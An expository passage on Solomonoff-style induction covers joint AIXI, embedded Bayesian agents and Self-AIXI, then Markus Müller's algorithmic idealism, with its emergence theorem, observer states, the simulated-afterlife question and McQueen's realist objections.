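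Wyeth and Hutter also prove that the total probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero along some series of actions. AIXI's mixture ξ includes the echo as a hypothesis with a fixed prior weight, and the echo gives each correct percept probability 1, so the total under ξ never falls below that weight. Joint AIXI's distribution therefore doesn't dominate ξ. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ doesn't dominate joint AIXI's distribution either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

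Normalisation removes the problem for every deterministic environment in the class that keeps producing percepts. The probability of the correct percept then approaches 1 whatever the adversary does.

Together, these results show that the gap causes the problem with the echo. Once normalisation removes the gap, the wrong percept gets almost no probability in the long run, so the gap must be what keeps the unnormalised probability of the right percept down. The gap comes from programs that account for the latest action and then print nothing. If it represents death, joint AIXI keeps assigning a real chance to dying from pressing a harmless button. If it represents ignorance, some programs have run out of predictions, and it makes sense to rely on the ones that haven't. Wyeth counts the success of normalisation as evidence for the ignorance interpretation, and reports having heard no other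 sensible high-level explanation for that success.

Nobody has extended the positive result to environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think an extension is unlikely, but the question is open. They also don't know how well joint AIXI does when it picks its own actions. It may never produce the series of actions that an adversary would choose, in which case it might learn to behave well in any reasonable environment. Wyeth and Hutter think these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to build a separate mixture for environments that leaves out the actions.

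### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the adversary by combining self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each hypothesis of their embedded Bayesian agent is a "universe" that combines the agent's own policy with an environment that may contain other agents. They construct a class of universes that includes all the computable ones and the true one, which contains the agent. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, including those of its own actions.

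The work mainly concerns agents that have to predict each other. When each of two agents tries to work out what the other expects it to do, the reasoning can regress endlessly. The construction gives them consistent answers. Because an agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings are linked, it can also reason that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations.

Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that one gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a higher score whatever the other does, so causal decision theory recommends it. Let q be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. An embedded agent expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is greater than 5/7.

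A Solomonoff prior already favors the belief that the other agent is similar, so designers don't have to add it. A program can store an agent once and run it twice, so a universe with two copies takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, and therefore has a higher prior probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

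### What the longer string leaves out

Predicting its own actions gives an agent some of what Bensinger wanted. Suppose a robot finds a magnet that would scramble its decision-making circuits. AIXI has no hypothesis about how it would choose afterwards. Joint AIXI might have one, because a program that simulates the robot's computer can output the erratic actions along with the percepts. But joint AIXI plans as though it will pick the best action in every later cycle, even when it predicts otherwise, so it may not see the harm in touching the magnet. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own policy after that, so it can account for the erratic actions. Wyeth and Hutter say that joint AIXI could adopt the same strategy.

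These agents weaken the Cartesian boundary, because the rules that explain their percepts now explain their actions too. But they still assign probabilities to strings of their own experience, which now include their actions. A universe, in the sense of Meulemans and colleagues, affects prediction only through the probabilities it gives to the agent's actions and percepts. So the agent, like M, can't distinguish two universes that differ only in whether the locked cupboard contains jam.

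An agent can therefore give up much of the boundary and remain as phenomenalist as before. Adding more kinds of symbol to the string won't give it a belief about the jam, because that would require probabilities over cupboards and their contents. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has such probabilities, but Wyeth and Hutter leave it out of their study because they consider it too great a departure from AIXI.

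## Physics built from first-person prediction, 2017 to 2026

Solomonoff induction assigns probabilities only to a reasoner's own experiences, which Bensinger considered a fault. Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, has built a theory of physics on the same feature. The theory starts from the question "What will I see next?" and uses a version of Solomonoff's universal distribution to answer it, without assuming an external world.

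The approach first appeared in 2017 in *Law without law*, whose journal version followed in 2020. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) presents it with less mathematics, and *Foundations of Physics* published that paper in 2026. Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version, adds answers to common objections.

### A question for the doctor

The updated paper opens with a patient in 2048 who has a few days to live. The patient has paid a company called AfterMath to scan them shortly after death, which will destroy the body, and then run them as a computer simulation. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a former physicist, laughs and calls this a non-question. There is a human being now, and there will be a computer running a simulation later. The patient knows both facts, so the doctor can't see what is left to be uncertain about.

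The doctor accepts that the simulation will run but denies that there is any further fact about whether the patient will be the one who wakes up in it. No experiment could reveal such a fact to anyone but the patient. AfterMath could scan thousands of people and ask each simulation whether it had just woken from its deathbed. Every one would say yes, even if the originals had all died and left copies with their memories.

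Müller finds the doctor's position absurd because the patient will experience one outcome or another, so it should be possible to say what to expect, at least in probabilities. The doctor could fairly reply that this assumes the fact in dispute. Müller also argues on practical grounds that people may face this choice within a century or so, and the doctor's view would give them no guidance.

### States and chances

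An observer state, which Müller now calls a self state, is a complete description of the information in an observer at one moment. It covers memories and current observations, including whatever the observer isn't aware of. The observer needn't be human or conscious. The 2020 paper has three postulates:

- To have a first-person perspective is to be in some observer state at each subjective moment. Observer states correspond one to one to finite strings of bits.
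- If you are in state x now, your next state is x0 or x1, and algorithmic probability determines the chance of each.
- The theory predicts only what holds for every choice of universal machine. Its predictions follow from the other two postulates alone, with no external world or laws of physics.

Algorithmic probability, written P, is M after the normalisation that Solomonoff preferred. The transition probability, or chance that the next bit is b, is

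P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

The normalisation removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as death, so every state has a next state.

In the earlier example with the pendulum and the alternator, a predictor that had seen 010 gave a probability of 5/7 that the next bit would be 1. For Solomonoff, that number is a forecast about a stream that something else produces. For Müller, it would be the actual chance that an observer in state 010 will next be in state 0101. The observer doesn't have to calculate or believe it. Müller gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table, which has a large chance of entering a state of falling even if it is too stupid to hold beliefs.

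Müller begins his case for this choice with ordinary physics. Suppose a camera films Times Square. Physics assigns a tiny probability to footage in which all the pedestrians float up into the sky. If a program can compute the probabilities that physics assigns, then by Solomonoff's convergence theorem, predictions of the footage made with algorithmic probability converge to those made with physics. Physics yields no answer to the patient's question, but induction still can, so Müller proposes to trust induction there too.

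Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the data come from a computable source. Müller removes the source and makes induction itself the law that determines what happens.

### How a world emerges

Müller then has to explain why anyone seems to live in a world at all. He starts with single regularities, each defined by a yes-or-no test that a program can run on an observer's state, such as whether at least 90 per cent of its bits are ones. If a yes can always be followed by another yes, and the answer has been yes at every step so far, the chance of another yes approaches 1 as the steps accumulate. This also holds for contrived tests, such as one that reverses its verdict after a billion steps, but simple regularities become stable much sooner.

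The main theorem brings such regularities together under one probabilistic law. In Solomonoff's theorem, a computable distribution μ produces the bits. Müller lets P produce them and asks whether its chances will come to match those of some computable μ. For every such μ,

P{ P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 as n grows } ≥ 2^−K(μ)

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine produce bits with the probabilities of μ.

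The proof uses the set S of infinite strings along which the chances converge to μ. By Solomonoff's theorem, an infinite string generated by μ is in S with probability 1. By dominance, P gives any set of strings at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so P(S) is at least 2^−K(μ). Müller calls this "inverse Solomonoff induction".

Suppose a short program would print the future states of Alice, a guinea pig in the 2020 paper, with the right probabilities. Alice's state is only what appears on the output tape, and a machine running the program would hold much more in its working memory. Alice can predict what will happen to her by modelling the rest of the computation, much as people model an approaching tiger. Müller identifies this computation with her external world.

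The computation starts in a simple state and becomes more complicated, so if Alice reasons backwards, she will arrive at something like a big bang. Simple laws can still produce a very complex record of her observations, because the program can read random bits, as a program for coin tosses does.

The theorem requires the law μ to be computable. μ must also be a full probability distribution, so it can't describe a world in which the observer's stream may end. The observer's state must grow one bit at a time and never lose anything. Even then, the theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) adds that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't prove that any particular way of representing an observer's state is correct.

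A more serious limitation is that the guarantee can be tiny. If a program for our world and one person's place in it takes ten million bits, the theorem guarantees a chance of at least 2^−10,000,000. It gives its largest guarantees to much duller streams, such as endless zeros or fair coin tosses, whose programs take only a few bits. Müller also doesn't know whether the chances are certain to settle into some computable law.

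An observer who already remembers years of lawful experience can ignore the dull streams, because the chances of what comes next depend on the observer's present state. This explains why a lawful world continues, but Müller wanted to explain why observers find themselves in one to begin with. The theorem shows that a world as rich as ours can emerge from the postulates, but not that we should have expected one.

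### Alice, Bob and the sunrise

Suppose Alice, so far alone in her world, meets another guinea pig, Bob. Her world contains a string that describes Bob's state, and the laws of her world give probabilities for how that string will grow. Müller calls these third-person probabilities P₃rd. Bob's first-person probabilities, P₁st, come from algorithmic probability applied to the same string. In ordinary physics the two would be the same by definition. Here Müller has to prove that if Alice will almost certainly see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, Bob will almost certainly see it rise.

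The proof applies Solomonoff's theorem again. Alice's world is computable, so P₃rd is also computable if a program can read Bob's state from that world. The difference between P₁st and P₃rd then goes to zero as Bob's string grows, with probability 1 in Alice's world. This result requires that Bob's string keep growing forever and never lose a bit. Müller says that Alice and Bob inhabit the same world when these conditions hold.

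If Bob's state contains too little information, what probably happens to him can differ from what Alice will probably see happen to him. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe his state, but 160,000 to describe the laws of Alice's world and his place in it. A program that lists Bob's state and then continues quite differently is about 159,000 bits shorter than one that simulates Alice's world, so such programs account for most of Bob's first-person probability. In such cases, Müller calls the Bob that Alice sees a "probabilistic zombie". The claim about how much information is enough is a conjecture, which Müller supports with an informal argument.

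The 2026 version calls them "probabilistic changelings". The earlier name suggests a body with nobody inside, which isn't what Müller means. In the paper's main example, you simulate a simple world and watch an inhabitant called Charlie, whose state is rich enough for the probabilities to agree. You then place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house, which changes what you will see Charlie do next. But Charlie's first-person chances depend only on Charlie's state, which you haven't changed, so Charlie will probably go on experiencing the world without the rabbit. You now see a very unlikely continuation of Charlie, who may be as conscious as before.

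Müller applies the same idea to a problem in cosmology. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations would produce "Boltzmann brains", clumps of matter that briefly match a human brain, including false memories. Suppose that 10⁹⁰ of them match Bob's present state, and only one Bob lives on a planet. If Bob is equally likely to be any of these, including the one on a planet, he should expect his surroundings to dissolve into chaos at any moment.

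Müller identifies Bob with the state itself, not with any of the objects that carry it, so the number of copies doesn't affect what Bob should expect. His expectations depend on which short programs account for the state. A program that follows Bob on his planet has a reasonable chance of producing his orderly memories. A program that scans the universe for anything resembling a brain may be just as short, but has almost no chance of producing them. A program that searches for exactly these memories has to contain them, which makes it long, as with Hutter's observer programs. Bob should therefore expect an ordinary day.

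A theory that starts from one observer's state can be accused of solipsism. Müller replies that all observer states exist as mathematical objects, so the theory allows for every possible mind. But this makes the agreement between Alice and Bob less impressive. The theorem applies to a suitable string in any computable process, including one Alice never encounters, so it doesn't make the Bob she meets any more real than a Bob in another program.

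### What the patient should expect

Müller advises the patient to "be hopeful", but the theory gives a rule of thumb rather than an exact probability. A future is more likely if computing it from the present state takes little extra information. The patient may therefore experience the simulated world if it is algorithmically simple, but probably won't experience a complicated paradise designed around their wishes. The patient may not have needed to pay, because the simulated world exists as mathematics whether or not AfterMath runs it.

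Müller draws ethical conclusions from the same reasoning. In Müller's view, running a closed simulation, one that takes in no information from outside, harms nobody even if a creature in it suffers, just as watching a documentary about a war doesn't hurt the soldiers in it, and turning the simulation off doesn't kill the creature. But if programmers intervene or talk to the creature, their world becomes part of the best explanation of its states, and how they treat it matters. These conclusions are alarming given that Müller calls the postulates behind them "deficient", and anyone planning such a simulation would want much better evidence first.

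### The opposite direction from Hutter

Hutter and Müller both connect M to worlds with observers in them. Hutter assumes an objective world, and uses separate programs to generate it and to find the observer. Müller starts from the observer's chances of having different experiences. In his theory, a single short program both generates the world and finds the observer, and it matters only because its probabilities match those chances. Hutter would say that your experience is orderly because you live in a lawful universe, whereas Müller would say that you seem to live in one because the chances favour orderly experience.

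Müller and Hutter both rely on versions of M, so ordinary observations are unlikely to decide between their theories. Müller does not assume an objective world, but he has to accept algorithmic probability as a basic law. Hutter can derive the bias towards short programs, but only by assuming that all computable universes are real.

### The choice of machine and of code

The probability of the next bit depends on the universal machine, and the right choice of machine can make it almost any number between 0 and 1. It seems odd for a law of nature to depend on an arbitrary choice. Müller addresses this with the third postulate, which allows any machine as long as it is then kept fixed, and counts only results that hold for every machine as predictions. Newton's physics predicts outcomes, quantum theory predicts only their probabilities, and Müller's theory predicts only what a set of probability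 distributions has in common. Müller argues in the 2020 paper that nature may contain no more structure than that.

The reply works well for long-run results, such as the emergence theorem, and for alternatives that differ greatly in simplicity. Suppose that changing the machine alters the length of any program by at most 500 bits. This can shift the comparison between two futures by about 1,000 bits, so a future that was simpler by 10,000 bits is still simpler. The reply works less well for the patient, who asks about a single event. If waking in the simulation and some rival future are about equally simple, the theory doesn't determine which is more likely.

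Müller proves that some choices about how to write experience as a string of bits make no difference. For example, you can swap all the zeros and ones, or recode the states in any other computable and reversible way that keeps the order in which the bits arrived. Recoding the output of a universal machine in this way produces another universal machine, so the set of distributions stays the same.

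The proof doesn't cover the choice of what to encode. A description of your whole brain contains different information from a description of half of it, so recoding can't turn one into the other. Müller allows both as self states, along with the contents of a hard disk and the state of the Earth, and argues that each contains enough data about our world for induction to give nearly the same predictions as physics. That is plausible in ordinary situations, but it is much less clear that predictions from different self states would agree about what follows a brain scan, where there is no physical prediction for them to converge on.

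### Forgetting

In the existing mathematics, a state x always contains all its earlier states, because each step only adds a bit. People forget things, so the model fits them only approximately. Müller calls this the "erasure problem" and was still working on it in 2026. According to *Algorithmic Idealism I*, it is therefore too early to claim without qualification that the theory has proved that the complete physical world we observe emerges.

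Because of this gap, the theory also explains little about death. If a meteorite is about to hit Bob, Alice may see him die, but the postulates still give Bob a next state. Müller suspects that this immortality is partly an artefact of the model's lack of forgetting. In a better model, Bob might lose most of his memory and, in effect, start again somewhere else.

Müller hopes that forgetting will also explain some of quantum theory. When two distant measurements share only causes from their common past, Bell inequalities limit how strongly their results can be correlated. On one standard scale the limit is 2, but quantum theory allows about 2.83. In Müller's thought experiment, Alice forgets half of the runs and returns each time to her earlier state. Her chances depend only on that state, so for her it is as if those runs had never happened. The remaining runs are a biased sample with correlations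 that reach 4, above both the classical and quantum limits. As in quantum theory, these correlations still can't carry a message from one place to the other. The example assumes that a version of the emergence theorem still holds when observers forget.

### Who makes the transition

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, debates the theory with its author, Müller, in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026). They first state the theory together, then McQueen objects and Müller replies.

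McQueen argues that the transition probability isn't well defined, because it is unclear what makes the transition. "If you are in state x now, you will be in state y next" seems to describe a self that passes from one state to another. But Müller also says that you are a pattern, which suggests that there is no self beyond the states. McQueen compares these options to two theories of personal identity that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed, and argues that neither works here.

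Both are awkward. A self that passes between states would be an extra ingredient that the postulates don't mention. If there are only states, then 0100 and 0101 both exist, as all strings do, and it is hard to say what has a 5/7 chance of happening. The doctor could make the same complaint about the patient's "I".

Müller clearly prefers to have only states. In *Law without law*, he treats it as meaningless to ask whether a time traveller who meets an older self is one observer or two. The joint paper compares transitions to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a measurement creates one branch for each result. The observer in each branch experiences a random result, although no outside record identifies one as real. The comparison is helpful, but many-worlds theorists can derive the branches from a physical wave function, while Müller has only the strings. McQueen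 and Müller report that the objections led to new developments in the theory, and they leave the verdict to their readers.

### A world or a useful fiction

Müller holds that the external world is real but not fundamental. If a brick is about to hit Alice, the coming pain will make the brick's metaphysical status seem unimportant to her. Under the theorem's conditions, the world also gives the right chances for what Bob will experience, so it is more than a summary of Alice's own predictions. Yet *Algorithmic idealism* calls the computations that play the part of worlds "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions", and no actual machine has to run them.

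An observer's experience also doesn't determine a single fiction, because different programs can produce the same probabilities, as the pendulum and the alternator did. Müller compares the choice among these programs to the choice between coordinate systems, and conjectures that any one law has only a limited number of shortest programs.

If the jam in the locked cupboard never affects any observer's state, someone who uses Solomonoff induction only for prediction can still say that the cupboard has definite contents that nobody will ever know. On Müller's view, there seems to be no further fact about the contents to know. A realist will find this hard to accept.

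It is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter. Müller argues that if the theory's publicly testable predictions are right, we have reason to trust its private ones. The public predictions could be wrong, for instance if the theory predicted large fluctuations in the laws of nature or a world without quantum effects. But where the theory agrees with physics, a realist can explain the same success by saying that physics is true. Müller suggests testing the private predictions by being copied into a simulation or by dying. Even then, if the patient woke up in the simulation and concluded that the doctor was wrong, a mere copy with the patient's memories would conclude the same.
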